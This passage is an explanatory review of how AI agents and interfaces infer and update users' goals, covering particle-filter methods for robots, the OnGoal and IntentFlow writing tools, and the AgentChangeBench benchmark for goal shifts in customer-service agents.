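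GOOD would need a slightly different version of this check. Its goal sets are competing guesses, so most are bound to be wrong and low precision for additions would be normal. It would be better to check whether at least one set contains everything the user has asked for and nothing they have withdrawn. If no set does, the agent has missed an addition, and if it deletes the only set that does, it has made a wrongful removal. Researchers could also test the filter by counting wrongful removals with and without the instruction to always propose some removals.

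Some errors should count for more than others, since losing "no dairy" is worse than losing "candles". *HaluMem* includes a weighted form of recall for this purpose, but the weights need to be set by clear rules. When Fox and colleagues had two models grade the importance of the same medical details, the models' agreement was only 0.18, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A different pair of models that followed a written rubric reached 0.66.

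Reference lists can be made without manual annotation. Zhang and colleagues script the user's additions, deletions and replacements in advance, so they know the correct list at the end of each conversation. In an audit, 95 percent of their test conversations led back to the intended final request. Replacing their tracker's list with the correct one raised the mean task score from 0.467 to 0.549. The same substitution in GOOD would show how much of its remaining error comes from the goal list and how much from the planner.

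## Robots that keep goals as weighted samples

Both versions of GOOD lose evidence. The first scores a goal only on the latest reply, and the second gives each new goal set a blank record. A *particle filter*, a method that roboticists have long used to estimate a robot's position, can avoid both problems. It represents a belief by a limited number of weighted hypotheses, called *particles*. When each particle is a candidate goal, the filter works in four steps:

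1. **Propose.** Generate goals that fit the situation.
2. **Weight.** Multiply each goal's weight by the likelihood of what the person just did.
3. **Discard.** Remove goals that have lost most of their weight. Many filters do this by *resampling*, which means drawing a new set of particles at random in proportion to their weights.
4. **Replenish.** Propose new goals to fill the gaps, then repeat.

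### Guessing a word from a tower of blocks

Tan, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, use a particle filter to model how people guess each other's goals. In their game, Block Words, an observer watches someone stack lettered blocks and guesses the English word they are spelling. Depending on the round, the blocks can spell between 145 and 807 words. There is no dialogue, so the observer's only evidence is which block moves where.

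A simple statistical model of spelling proposes words that would complete a tower. For example, when the person puts *i* on top of *n* and *k*, it proposes "pink". The person then puts *t* on top of *p*, which someone spelling "pink" wouldn't do because they would need *p* next. A program that only made proposals would keep guessing "pink", because it is still a natural way to complete "ink".

The filter therefore checks each word against a plan for spelling it, and treats wasteful actions as exponentially less likely. At the setting that best matched people's guesses, an action that adds two steps to the shortest plan is about a seventh as likely as the best action. The weight of a newly proposed word $g$ is

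$$w(g) = \frac{P(g)\,P(a_1,\dots,a_t \mid g)}{Q(g)}$$

Here $P(g)$ is the prior, $P(a_1,\dots,a_t \mid g)$ is the likelihood of all the actions so far, and $Q(g)$ is the probability that the spelling model proposes the word. Dividing by $Q(g)$ stops a word from gaining weight just because the model proposes it often. The weight of a word added late still depends on how well it explains all the person's earlier actions.

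A filter with few particles is fast, but it can delete plausible goals by chance. Suppose *t* had been covering *w*, so moving it would make sense if the goal were "wink". The model proposes "pink" three times and "wink" once, in proportion to their priors. If the move is ten times as likely under "wink", "pink" falls from 0.75 to 0.23 of the total weight. If the filter then draws two particles at random, it loses "pink" 59 percent of the time, compared with less than 1 percent if it draws 20.

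Tan and colleagues had 100 people each play eight of 16 rounds. At every pause, the players typed as many guesses as they liked and deleted those they no longer believed. A correct word earned ten cents divided by the number of guesses on the list, so adding guesses reduced the payment for a correct one. The table compares the players with the filter and two alternatives. An overlap of 1 would mean identical guesses.

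| Method | Overlap with people's guesses | Average probability of the true word | Seconds per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter with 2 particles | 0.35 | 0.177 | 0.08 |
| 2 proposals, never checked | 0.30 | 0.145 | 0.0004 |
| Exact inference over every word | 0.31 | 0.153 | 7.31 |

The overlap between two halves of the players was only 0.44, so 0.35 is a good result. But Tan and colleagues tuned the filter to match people's guesses, so its small lead is weaker evidence. The rounds modelled on "pink", in which the obvious completions made no sense, are more convincing. People and the filter both did considerably better in those rounds than unchecked proposals, so people seem to test their guesses against what they see. The filter also beat exact inference on accuracy, probably because a small sample stays biased towards its proposals, which continue the towers already under way.

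### A household robot's tree of guesses

*Tru-POMDP* (Tang, He and colleagues, June 2025) applies particles to a simulated kitchen robot that receives vague instructions, such as to make the snacks clearly visible for a housewarming party. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a mathematical model of acting without seeing the whole situation. The robot doesn't know which snacks the person means, and many may be in closed cupboards. Each particle therefore combines a goal with a guess about where the hidden objects are now.

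An LLM builds the particles through a *tree of hypotheses* with three levels:

1. **Which objects?** The LLM lists up to three combinations, such as chips and croissants, and gives each a confidence score.
2. **Where should they go?** It chooses a destination for each object.
3. **Where are they now?** For each object out of sight, a separate query returns up to three closed places, again with confidence scores.

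Each path through the tree is one particle, and its weight is proportional to the product of the scores along the path. For example, if the LLM scores chips and croissants 0.6, the pantry 0.5 for the chips, and a drawer 0.4 for the croissants, the product is 0.12. Asking in stages matters, because when Tang and colleagues had the LLM write all its hypotheses in a single query, the robot did worse than when it kept only the most likely hypothesis. Choudhury and colleagues found something similar in 20 Questions, where using an unfiltered list could do worse than using no list.

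After each action, the robot compares what it sees with what each particle predicts and removes any particle that doesn't match. This is hard elimination, as in the shopping agent CUP. It is safe in the simulation because the robot sees the contents of open areas perfectly, but a real robot could eliminate the true hypothesis if its camera missed a bag of chips.

These observations show where things are, and only indirectly what the person wants. If the fridge contains no chips, the robot removes every particle that places them there, but serving chips remains a candidate goal in any particle that places them elsewhere. The robot drops the goal only after ruling out every place it had considered. It can't ask the person questions, so it learns about wrong goals from a list of failed arrangements, which goes into the LLM's prompt.

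### When too little weight survives

The robot asks the LLM for new particles when the surviving weight $w$ falls below 0.3. It combines them with the survivors using the formula

$$b_{\text{new}} = b_{\text{surviving}} + (1-w)\, b_{\text{LLM}}$$

The survivors keep their weights, and the new particles share the rest. If $w$ is 0.2, the new particles get 0.8 between them. With invented particles:

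| Particle | Weight before mixing | Weight after mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Survivor: chips, in the pantry | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Survivor: crackers, in a drawer | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| New: apples, in the fridge | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| New: croissants, in a cabinet | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| New: iced tea, in the fridge | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Sum | | 1.00 |

Ordinary Bayesian updating would rescale the weights of the remaining goals to 0.75 and 0.25, leaving no weight for new ones. The mixing formula instead uses the lost weight as a sign that the list of goals was incomplete.

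That sign can mislead, because any informative observation removes a lot of weight. Suppose the robot thinks the chips are equally likely to be in any of five cupboards, and it finds them in one. Only 20 percent of the weight remains, even though the robot already had the correct guess. The LLM's new particles will put the chips in the right place, but they may contain different goals, and they get the other 80 percent of the weight. GOOD's first version reduces this risk by proposing new goals only when its placeholder wins.

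### Results in two sets of kitchens

Tang and colleagues generated 300 tasks in five kitchens with up to 29 closed areas each. A third of the tasks required two objects, a third required three, and the rest required four to eight. Every method used GPT-4.1 as its language model. The main baselines were *ReAct*, in which the language model picks each action after seeing the result of the last one, and *Reflexion*, which adds a written review after repeated failures.

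On tasks with three or more unknown objects, both baselines succeeded less than 20 percent of the time. Better instructions raised their success rate to around 40 percent. Tru-POMDP succeeded more often than either and used the fewest tokens. It also beat a tree-search method that called an LLM throughout its search, but that method ran over the ten-minute limit on every task, so the comparison mostly shows that the other method was too slow. Regenerating all the particles at every step, instead of keeping the survivors, took up to three times as long and did worse on hard tasks.

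A later test by other researchers was less favourable to Tru-POMDP. *Evaluating Long-Horizon Robot Planning under Uncertainty* (Muriki, Aravindan and colleagues, 2026) adapted Tru-POMDP and ReAct to a different simulator and ran 450 episodes of each with the newer model GPT-5.6 Luna. ReAct completed 45 percent of its episodes and Tru-POMDP completed 33 percent. Tru-POMDP had a failure labelled "No Hypotheses" in 17.8 percent of its episodes, which suggests that the robot had no particles left to plan with.

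If all those episodes had succeeded, Tru-POMDP would have reached about 50 percent, so this failure alone could account for the gap. The test varied the robot's memory and the placement of objects, not what the user wanted, so it provides little evidence about choosing among candidate goals. It does show that the replenishing step has to work reliably, because a planner that searches over particles needs at least one, while ReAct can always choose another action.

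### Proposing goals while the user steers

*Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, September 2026) uses a particle filter for *shared autonomy*, in which a person steers a robot arm with a joystick and the robot helps with the movement. The system writes each goal as an action and an object, such as "open the oven". An LLM proposes goals from a description of the scene and a history of completed and rejected goals. The list of goals changes as the scene changes. For example, once the user has opened the oven, putting food in it becomes a likely goal.

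The system sends the same request to the LLM many times in parallel, then goes through the answers one by one and groups those that mean the same thing. This prevents paraphrases from taking up several places, as they could in the first GOOD agent. To decide when to stop, it uses the *Good-Turing estimate* of coverage:

$$\hat{C} = 1 - \frac{f_1}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of proposals so far and $f_1$ is the number of goals that have come up exactly once. Many one-off goals suggest that the LLM has more ideas to offer. The system stops when the estimate reaches 0.95 and drops the goals that came up only once. In this invented example, "open the cabinet" is the very first proposal and never comes up again:

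| Goal | Proposals | Starting weight |
|---|---|---|
| Open the oven | 8 | 0.42 |
| Pick up the sponge | 6 | 0.32 |
| Pick up the plate | 5 | 0.26 |
| Open the cabinet | 1 | dropped |

After 19 proposals, one goal has still been proposed only once, and the estimate is 0.947. The twentieth proposal raises the estimate to 0.95, and the system stops.

The estimate can also reach 1 much too early. If the first two proposals agree, no goal has come up exactly once, so the rule would stop with a single goal on the list. If 60 percent of the LLM's proposals are to pick up the sponge, the rule would stop with only that goal 36 percent of the time. Requiring a minimum number of proposals would prevent this, but Fu and colleagues don't mention one.

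For each goal, the robot then works out how it would move to help and compares that direction with the user's joystick movement. The closer the match, the higher the goal's likelihood. Once a goal's weight exceeds 0.8, the robot contributes a tenth of the movement, so the user can easily overrule it. If the user's movement points away from the direction the robot would take for every goal, the robot doesn't help, and the LLM takes this into account in its next proposals.

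No goal's weight can rise above 0.95, which makes it easier for the user to change course. Suppose one goal is at the cap, a second holds the remaining 0.05, and each new movement favours the second by a factor of seven. The second goal overtakes the first after two updates. Without a cap, the first goal could start out a million times as likely as the second, and it would then stay ahead for seven updates.

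### The user study

Twelve people used the arm for tabletop tasks in three scenes and compared the particle filter with three other methods. The first was plain joystick control. The second was SAPS, which blends the user's steering with a pretrained robot policy and had the advantage that users stated their goals aloud. The third was *CASPER* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2025), which also lists candidate goals. It runs several model calls and suggests a goal only if enough of them agree. Once the user confirms the goal, CASPER carries out the whole action by itself.

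In the two scenes where the researchers had supplied suitable skills, users succeeded more often and finished faster with the filter than with SAPS or CASPER. In the third scene, the robot started without skills and learned from the user's movements. Fu and colleagues report a success rate of 100 percent on the third attempt with the filter, compared with about 67 percent for SAPS. However, users repeated this scene only with the filter, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

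Users succeeded about as often and as quickly with the filter as with plain joystick control, but they spent less time steering. Eleven of the 12 users preferred the filter, and the other preferred plain control. Some complained that CASPER "kept interrupting by predicting the wrong goal." By contrast, in Liu and colleagues' own study of 13 people, CASPER raised the success rate from 76.4 percent with plain control to 88.9 percent. The two studies used different tasks and different language models.

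The study compared complete systems, so it doesn't show which part of the filter helped. Users may have liked the gentle assistance more than the better goal list. Testing the same arm with a fixed list, or with no record of rejected goals, would separate these effects.

### True goals that the model seldom proposes

A coverage of 0.95 means that the LLM's next proposal has an estimated 95 percent chance of repeating one it has already made, not that the list has a 95 percent chance of containing the user's goal. Coverage can be perfect even when the list is useless because the LLM never proposes what the user wants.

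Dropping one-off goals makes rare ones even harder to catch. If a goal makes up a share $q$ of the LLM's proposals, the chance that it comes up at least twice in $n$ proposals is

$$1 - (1-q)^n - nq(1-q)^{n-1}$$

With 20 proposals:

| Share of proposals | Comes up at least once | Comes up at least twice |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 33% | 6% |
| 5% | 64% | 26% |
| 10% | 88% | 61% |
| 20% | 99% | 93% |

A goal with a 2 percent share would therefore almost always be missing from the list. The LLM makes new proposals throughout the task, and ten independent rounds would raise the chance of keeping the goal at least once to 46 percent, but the user may have finished the job by hand by then.

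This failure occurred in one round of Block Words. The true word was "chump", but Tan and colleagues chose the moves to make "jump" and "hump" look likely. Most people and the filter with two particles missed "chump" until the twelfth and last step. Exact inference, which considered every word from the start, gave it a noticeable probability at step ten. Dividing by $Q(g)$ gives a rarely proposed word extra weight, but only once the word is among the samples.

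A robot could keep one-off goals at a low weight until it had checked them against the user's movements. This would take more computation, since the robot has to work out a helpful movement for every goal on the list. The robot could also ask the LLM for unusual goals whenever the user's movements fit none of the current ones.

### Rejected goals that come back

An LLM shown the same scene again will tend to propose the same goals. If 40 percent of its proposals are to pick up the sponge, deleting that goal achieves very little, because it is almost certain to reappear in the next 20 proposals and the user would have to keep rejecting it.

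The Block Words filter doesn't need a record of rejected goals. If the spelling model proposes "pink" again, the filter checks it against all the earlier moves, including the *t* on top of *p*, and rejects it again. The robot arm bases the starting weights for each new list on how often the LLM proposed each goal, so it depends on the history of rejected goals in the prompt. GOOD's proposal prompt has no such history.

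CASPER also gives the model a record of earlier refusals. In one example in its prompt, a person stops the robot from picking up a comedy book, so the robot should expect them to want the thriller. The interruptions that annoyed users in Fu and colleagues' study therefore can't be explained simply by the lack of a memory of rejection, since a record in the prompt helps only if the model uses it.

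The record can also exclude goals the user still has. CASPER's instructions tell the model to eliminate tasks the robot has already performed and not to pick up the same object again, but a user who drops an apple into the wrong bowl may want to pick it up again.

Tru-POMDP has a similar problem with combinations. It prompts the LLM to pay less attention to an object the more often it appears in failed arrangements. In an example from Tang and colleagues, three of the four failed arrangements put gluten-free cereal in the person's hand, where it belongs. Those arrangements failed because something else was missing or wrong. In this case, a separate list of correctly placed objects keeps the robot from undoing its work. A system without such a list could learn to avoid what the user wanted, so it should record which part of a goal set the user rejected and why.

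### A fixed list that never loses a goal

*HINT-Blimp* (Koley, Greenberg and colleagues, 2026) avoids both failures by never changing its list of destinations. The system is a small robotic airship that people direct by pushing it or by saying "left", "right", "straight" or "back". Each particle combines one of eight known destinations with a possible path, which can change during the interaction. The particles include paths because someone may push the blimp sideways to steer it around an obstacle.

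After each resampling, the filter keeps a minimum number of particles for every destination. Koley and colleagues point out that without this minimum, a single misleading push could permanently remove the true destination, since the filter never proposes new ones. Spoken directions also lower the weight of destinations that don't fit, without removing them.

Five people completed 300 trials. A trial counted as a success if the blimp reached the right destination within five pushes or commands. The success rate was 63 percent with voice alone and 86 percent when people could also push the blimp. Most people pushed the blimp in roughly the right direction, then gave a command to choose between nearby destinations.

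Koley and colleagues also simulated a bad prior by putting 40 percent of the particles on the destination farthest from the true one. The filter then needed 1.88 interactions on average, compared with 1.75 when all eight destinations started with equal shares. This was a fairly mild test, because the true destination still started with about 9 percent of the particles instead of 12.5 percent. The filter could not help a user who wanted a destination outside those eight.

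A robot can easily reserve particles for every goal when there are only eight destinations, but this is impossible when a goal can be any sentence. In that case, the robot could still reserve particles for each goal the user has mentioned and let the LLM's own guesses compete for the rest.

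## OnGoal: a goal list the user can see and correct

OnGoal is a chat interface for writing tasks from Georgia Tech and Adobe (Coscia, Guo and colleagues, 2025). It displays its goal list beside the conversation so that the user can check it. It only produces text, unlike a robot or an agent that acts through tools, and the user decides what to do with that text.

Such lists are still unusual. *How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 198 interactive AI systems for tasks such as writing, coding and design, and found that few represent what the user wants as an object the user can inspect, revise and reuse.

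### Infer, merge, evaluate

One LLM writes the replies in the chat. Separate calls to GPT-4o maintain the goal list in three stages:

1. **Infer.** The LLM copies out every clause in the user's message that is a question, request, offer or suggestion, and adds a sentence on how to address it. "I want to write a story" is a request, and "You should make the story happy" is a suggestion.
2. **Merge.** The LLM compares the new goals with the old list. It *combines* similar goals, *replaces* an old goal that a new one contradicts, and *keeps* the rest.
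3. **Evaluate.** The LLM checks the chat model's reply against each goal and decides whether the reply confirms, contradicts or ignores it. It also gives a one-sentence explanation and quotes phrases from the reply as evidence.

The user sees the results as green, red or yellow icons under each reply, and can click an icon to read the explanation. A side panel shows the full list and a timeline of the merges.

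The goals on this list are concurrent and have no probabilities. OnGoal treats each entry as something the user has asked for, so it cannot mark a goal as merely possible.

Evaluating a reply doesn't change the goal list. If a reply uses formal language, OnGoal marks the goal "use formal language" as confirmed, but keeps it on the list and checks the next reply against it too. This suits lasting conditions like "no dairy" better than it suits questions. "Why did you include a dog in the story?" needs only one answer, but OnGoal could mark it as ignored in every later reply until the user intervenes.

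Coscia and colleagues do not describe passing the goal list to the model that writes the replies. A mistake on the list therefore misleads the user, who may then ask for the wrong changes. In a shopping agent, by contrast, such a mistake could put the wrong food in the cart.

### A wrong replacement

In this invented example, a writer is working on travel tips for two bosses. The goal list contains "five paragraphs of tips" and "use conversational language". The writer then types "my other boss wants formal, technical language", and the LLM infers a third goal from this message. The table shows what each merge operation would do and how OnGoal should then evaluate a five-paragraph reply that is formal throughout.

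| Operation | Style goals after the merge | Evaluation of the formal reply |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | conversational; formal and technical | one contradicted, one confirmed |
| Combine | a mix of conversational and formal language | depends on how the LLM reads "a mix" |
| Replace | formal and technical | confirmed |

The writer has to satisfy both bosses, so both goals should stay. But the instruction in the LLM's merge prompt is to replace an old goal when a new one contradicts it. The writer would then lose the first boss's goal and the red icon that would have revealed the problem, leaving only green icons.

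The LLM is unlikely to detect this, because the merge prompt contains only the two lists of goals and not the messages they came from. The same new goal could come from "Actually, make it formal and technical", in which case replacing the old one would be correct. It could also come from "make the safety tips formal and technical", where both goals should stay but the new one applies only to the safety tips. OnGoal applies each goal to the whole reply, so it can record that limit only in the goal's wording.

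A tentative remark could also replace a firm requirement, since the merge prompt includes no instruction to consider how strongly the user holds each goal. According to Ram and colleagues, current systems almost never distinguish tentative preferences from commitments.

Withdrawn goals cause a smaller problem. The merge step has no delete operation, so "forget the metaphors" has to become a new goal that contradicts the old one, such as "leave out metaphors". A user who has just stopped caring about metaphors would end up with a goal that bans them.

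A safer design would ask the user about conflicts. *Semantic Commit* (2025) describes an editor for lists of statements, such as an AI agent's memory or a set of coding rules, that can highlight possible conflicts without changing anything. It has an "ambiguous" label for statements that might be compatible, which would fit the two bosses. Its pilot users regarded missed conflicts as catastrophic but could dismiss false alarms with a quick look. Few other tools help users handle conflicts. *IntentFlow* (Kim, Son and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 46 papers on generative AI systems and found only two with features for managing relationships among several intents.

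### Lock, complete and restore

OnGoal relies on the user to repair its bookkeeping, and each control deals with a different error.

| Control | What it does | Error it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Lock | stops the merge step from changing a goal | a wrong replacement or combination that might happen later |
| Complete | stops evaluating a goal | a finished goal that stays active |
| Restore | brings back a goal that an earlier merge removed | a wrong replacement or combination that has already happened |
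| New goal | adds a goal by hand | a goal that the infer stage missed |

In the example, the writer could restore "use conversational language" after the wrong merge, but should also lock it, because the LLM could replace it again if the writer later repeated the request for formal language. If the first boss changed her mind, though, the locked goal would stay on the list and OnGoal would keep marking formal replies as contradicting it.

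To restore a goal, the writer must also notice that it is gone. All the icons may be green after a wrong replacement, so the writer would have to read the list or the timeline to find the mistake.

None of these controls is designed for a goal that the LLM has misread or invented. The user can mark such a goal as complete, which stops the evaluations but gives the LLM no sign that the inference was wrong. *What Are You Really Trying to Do?* (Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) describes Tempo, a system that learns from users' corrections. Tempo infers a person's long-term goals from screenshots of everyday computer use. If it infers that someone wants to move to a more affordable city, the person can change this to building a stable home for a growing family. Tempo then treats the edit as a constraint on its later inferences.

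### Two bosses and six goals

Coscia and colleagues tested OnGoal with 20 people, ten using OnGoal and ten using a plainer chat interface. Most were students, and all had used LLM chat tools before. Each had 15 minutes to produce a five-paragraph article of tips, either on a weekend trip or on hosting an event at home. The LLM had to write all the text, and the article had to satisfy two bosses as far as possible:

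| | Creative boss | Pragmatic boss |
|---|---|---|
| Language | non-formal and conversational | formal and technical |
| Persuasion | storytelling and emotional appeal | research and evidence |
| Imagery | rich imagery and creative metaphors | facts rather than figurative language |

The researchers preloaded these six goals into both interfaces and locked them. They also disabled the lock, complete, restore and new-goal controls in OnGoal. The LLM could still infer and merge other goals, but it couldn't drop any of the six. The study therefore tested whether people benefit from seeing evaluations of a correct list. It provides almost no evidence about whether OnGoal can keep a list correct or whether users can repair one.

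The lock was important for this task because the two bosses disagree about language and imagery, and partly about persuasion. If participants had entered the goals one boss at a time and the LLM had followed the merge prompt, the second boss's goals could have replaced most of the first boss's.

The plainer interface showed the same six goals and any newly inferred ones, but no merges or evaluations. After each reply, participants in both groups judged whether it satisfied one randomly chosen goal, then reviewed whether all the replies so far had consistently satisfied it. After the task, they could check and revise those answers. The table gives the averages, with effort, demand and confidence rated from 1 to 5.

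| Measure | Plain chat | OnGoal |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | 66.5 s | 56.8 s |
| Evaluating the latest reply | 29.8 s | 34.1 s |
| Reviewing all replies | 19.7 s | 24.4 s |
| Checking the evaluation afterwards | 20.2 s | 26.6 s |
| Checking the review afterwards | 16.8 s | 30.0 s |
| Effort of reading | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| Effort of reviewing | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| Mental demand | 3.9 | 2.7 |
| Confidence when evaluating | 3.8 | 4.2 |

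OnGoal reduced only the time participants spent reading, although the paper's abstract reports that they spent less time with it. During the task, the three average times add up to 116 seconds with plain chat and 115 with OnGoal, because OnGoal users used the time they saved to check goals. Afterwards, with no time pressure, OnGoal users spent considerably longer on checking.

The reduction in effort is more convincing. Coscia and colleagues report strong evidence that OnGoal users found reviewing less effortful and the task less mentally demanding. With only ten people in each group, most of the other differences in the table could easily be due to chance.

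### Prompting and confidence

People using plain chat often put every goal into one long opening prompt, and when the LLM got stuck, they tended to repeat nearly the same request. OnGoal users varied their approach more. Some listed everything at the start, while others introduced a few goals at a time, such as a conflicting pair. Others never listed their goals and only asked for corrections. Several used the explanations to decide which part of the article to change. For example, one participant asked for richer imagery only in the sections where it would seem natural.

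These strategies didn't lead to more satisfied goals by OnGoal's own count. The LLM evaluated replies in both groups, although only OnGoal users could see the results. On average, it counted 3.7 of the six goals as confirmed for OnGoal users and 3.8 for the others. Coscia and colleagues report no independent ratings of the finished articles, so the study doesn't show whether OnGoal helped people write better ones.

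OnGoal did affect how sure people were of their judgements. Its users rated their confidence at 4.7 when they agreed with the LLM's evaluation and 3.5 when they disagreed. In the other group, who couldn't see the evaluations, confidence was 4.2 in both cases. Coscia and colleagues think seeing the evaluation probably caused this difference. This effect would be useful if the evaluations were reliable, but participants rated them fairly low.

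### Errors the participants found

OnGoal users rated the accuracy of the infer stage at 4.1 out of 5, the merge stage at 4.0 and the evaluate stage at 2.9. Their specific complaints were also about evaluations. One participant noticed that the LLM treated some of the same evidence as satisfying a goal in one place and as ignoring the goal in another. Another was confused by an "ignore" label because the part of the reply that mattered to them did satisfy the goal. A third described "fighting the LLM for what I wanted", because the labels made a matter of taste look right or wrong.

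One participant decided that a reply failed to meet a goal, then changed their mind after reading the phrases the LLM quoted as examples. These phrases let users check a verdict, but users who disagreed with the verdict had no way to correct it. Coscia and colleagues suggest adding a thumbs-down button or letting users edit evaluations.

Coscia and colleagues describe no specific errors in the inferred or merged goals, but this is weak evidence that those stages worked well, since the goals that mattered most were locked and participants had little reason to inspect the others. Participants also found the timeline and the event list, which show the merges, the least useful parts of the interface. The researchers didn't test any of the three stages against expert annotations, so the accuracy figures are only users' impressions, much as the scores for GOOD's goal updates came only from an LLM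 judge.

### A study with working list controls

Kim and colleagues tested a similar writing tool, IntentFlow, with its list controls switched on. Users can edit, delete, add or pin entries, adjust them with sliders and tags, and return to an earlier version of the list and text. Unlike OnGoal, IntentFlow generates the text from the list, so an edit to an entry directly changes what the LLM writes.

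Twelve people wrote one text with IntentFlow and another with an ordinary chat interface. The table shows the average number of actions per person.

| Action | Ordinary chat | IntentFlow |
|---|---|---|
| Adding an intent | 4.42 | 3.75 |
| Adjusting an intent | 1.17 | 4.50 |
| Correcting a misunderstanding | 4.33 | 0.50 |
| Deleting an intent | 0.17 | 1.00 |
| Returning to an earlier version | 3.42 | 0.92 |

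People using ordinary chat spent much of their effort repeating what they had already said. With IntentFlow, they made small adjustments instead and reported less effort and frustration. This is better evidence for an editable list than the OnGoal study provides, though IntentFlow's sliders and its links between intents and text may have contributed as much as the list.

The fall in corrections may also partly reflect how Kim and colleagues classified the actions. Participants labelled their own chat messages, but the researchers' software automatically labelled any slider movement as an adjustment. Moving a slider because the LLM had misunderstood therefore counted as an adjustment in IntentFlow, while a message sent for the same reason would have counted as a correction in the chat.

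Kim and colleagues also had 60 people check the lists that IntentFlow inferred from 12 opening prompts. Evaluators agreed that the list was reasonably complete in 95 percent of responses and that its entries were distinct in 87 percent. Each list came from a single prompt, so these figures cover only the first drafts, not the merges that follow.

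## Tool-using agents when the user changes the goal

OnGoal only produces text, so a writer who changes their mind can ask for another draft. Other agents use *tools*, functions that look up or change records in another system. They may already have moved a flight or refunded an order by the time the user changes the goal. Several benchmarks test how these agents handle a *goal shift*, a change in what the user wants done. None of the benchmarks requires a goal list, so an agent can reread the conversation at each turn instead.

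### Replaced, postponed and constrained goals

A user who interrupts a task may want to replace the goal, postpone it or add a constraint to it. A correct goal list would change differently in each case, as in this invented conversation with an airline's agent:

| The customer's message | Kind of change | Active goal | Waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Move my Friday flight to Denver to Saturday." | first goal | move the Denver flight to Saturday | |
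| "It has to land before noon." | added constraint | move the Denver flight to Saturday, landing before noon | |
| "Wait, first add a bag to my Boston booking." | postponed goal | add a bag to the Boston booking | move the Denver flight to Saturday, landing before noon |
| "Thanks. Actually, just cancel the Denver flight." | replaced goal | cancel the Denver flight | |

The constraint in the second row narrows the choice of flights but leaves the goal in place. In the third row, the agent sets the Denver flight aside with its constraint attached. If the customer had said nothing more after the bag, the agent should have returned to the Denver flight without a reminder. In the last row, the agent deletes the move to Saturday along with "landing before noon", which doesn't apply to a cancelled flight. It still needs the customer's identity and booking number, so it can't delete everything connected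 with the old goal.

Removing a goal also doesn't undo what the agent has done to achieve it. If the agent had already moved the flight to Saturday, its list of goals would be correct after the last message, but the customer might have paid a change fee for nothing.

### Scripted shifts in AgentChangeBench

*AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) tested customer-service agents on 315 tasks (50 in banking, 100 for an airline and 165 in retail). An LLM plays the customer, with one of five personas, ranging from a patient beginner to an impatient business traveller. Each task has a fixed sequence of goals that the agent never sees, such as verifying the customer's identity, reviewing transactions and disputing a charge. The simulated customer moves to the next goal at a natural point, for example after four turns on the same goal, after a helpful step, or when the agent asks if there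 is anything else.

After the conversation, an LLM judge reads the transcript and counts the turns from each goal change until the agent acknowledges the new goal, until it first calls a relevant tool, and until it achieves the goal. In the paper's example, the user changes goals at turn 10. The agent acknowledges the new goal at turn 12, calls a relevant tool at turn 13 and achieves the goal at turn 15, so the recovery times are 2, 3 and 5 turns.

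Measuring the three times separately helps a developer locate a delay. An agent with times of 2, 3 and 15 would have understood the customer quickly but struggled with the task, while one with times of 9, 10 and 12 would have noticed the shift late. All three times concern the new goal, so they don't show whether the agent returned to a postponed one.

The main results come from tasks the researchers wrote for this benchmark. Newer models have since replaced all three models tested, so the figures show how agents performed in 2025.

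| | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline: shifts recovered | 92.2% | 79.2% | 48.6% |
| Airline: average task score | 59.5% | 69.9% | 40.0% |
| Retail: duplicate tool calls | 89.1% | 65.4% | 66.5% |

Two of these figures are doubtful because the paper's appendix contradicts them. The appendix says the researchers didn't have enough credits to assess Gemini's recovery on the new airline tasks. It also lists Claude's 65.4 percent under an older set of retail tasks, adapted from an earlier benchmark, and gives 75.9 percent for the new set.

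### What "recovered" means

A shift counts as recovered if the agent acknowledges the new goal and doesn't transfer the customer to a human. The agent doesn't have to achieve the goal or even call a tool. This helps explain how Claude could recover from fewer airline shifts than GPT-4o and still get a higher task score, which gives credit for correct actions, required information and following the rules.

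In practice, the recovery rate mostly measures transfers. For these three models, the percentage of shifts recovered and the percentage with a transfer add up to between 96 and 100 in every set of tasks for which the appendix reports them, so at most 4 percent of shifts failed only because the agent never acknowledged the new goal. Rana and colleagues attribute Gemini's low airline rate to late detection and say that Gemini often continues with the old plan for several turns. But an agent that acknowledges a shift ten turns late still counts as recovered, so the rate doesn't measure how late the agent was.

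A transfer to a human can also be the right decision. In the first message of a sample banking conversation, the customer asks GPT-4o to unlock a card and then dispute a charge. The agent unlocks the card, but the dispute tool returns an error suggesting the charge is already in dispute. The customer then asks about wire transfer limits. The agent has no tool that provides this information, so it transfers the customer to a human. Under the benchmark's rule, this can't count as a recovery, even though the agent understood every request.

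The sample also shows that some shifts are easy to detect. The customer names both scripted goals at the start, so moving from the card to the dispute isn't a change of mind. Rana and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated customers often announce their shifts.

An acknowledgment doesn't guarantee that the agent will act on the change either. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) interrupted agents that were using websites. In one case, an agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user told it to start from Randyland, a different place in the same city. AgentChangeBench's rule would count it as a recovery if the agent acknowledged the message but left the old starting point in the "From" field and reported times for the wrong route, as an agent that fails this task may do.

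### Repeated tool calls

In the new retail tasks, GPT-4o made 663 tool calls, and the benchmark flagged 591 of them as duplicates. It flags a call if the call exactly repeats another within three turns, or if the agent has made more than two calls to the same function in a batch. An agent that looks up three different orders could therefore get a flag without repeating anything. This second rule accounts for about a third of GPT-4o's flagged calls, but 58 percent of all its calls were still exact repeats.

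GPT-4o's duplicate rate was 89.1 percent in the new retail tasks and 13.5 percent in the new airline tasks, even though it faced only 50 goal shifts in retail and 90 in airline. Goal shifts alone therefore don't explain the repetition. The way the retail tasks and tools work probably matters more. An agent that looks up the same order twice needs a record of what its tools have already returned, which a list of the customer's goals wouldn't provide.

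### Intent that changes turn by turn

Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, use a more precise model of a goal shift. At each turn, the user's intent has four parts: the task, its details, the subset of those details that the user has revealed so far, and the correct answer. Suppose the user asks for a restaurant in New York. The intent can then change in three ways:

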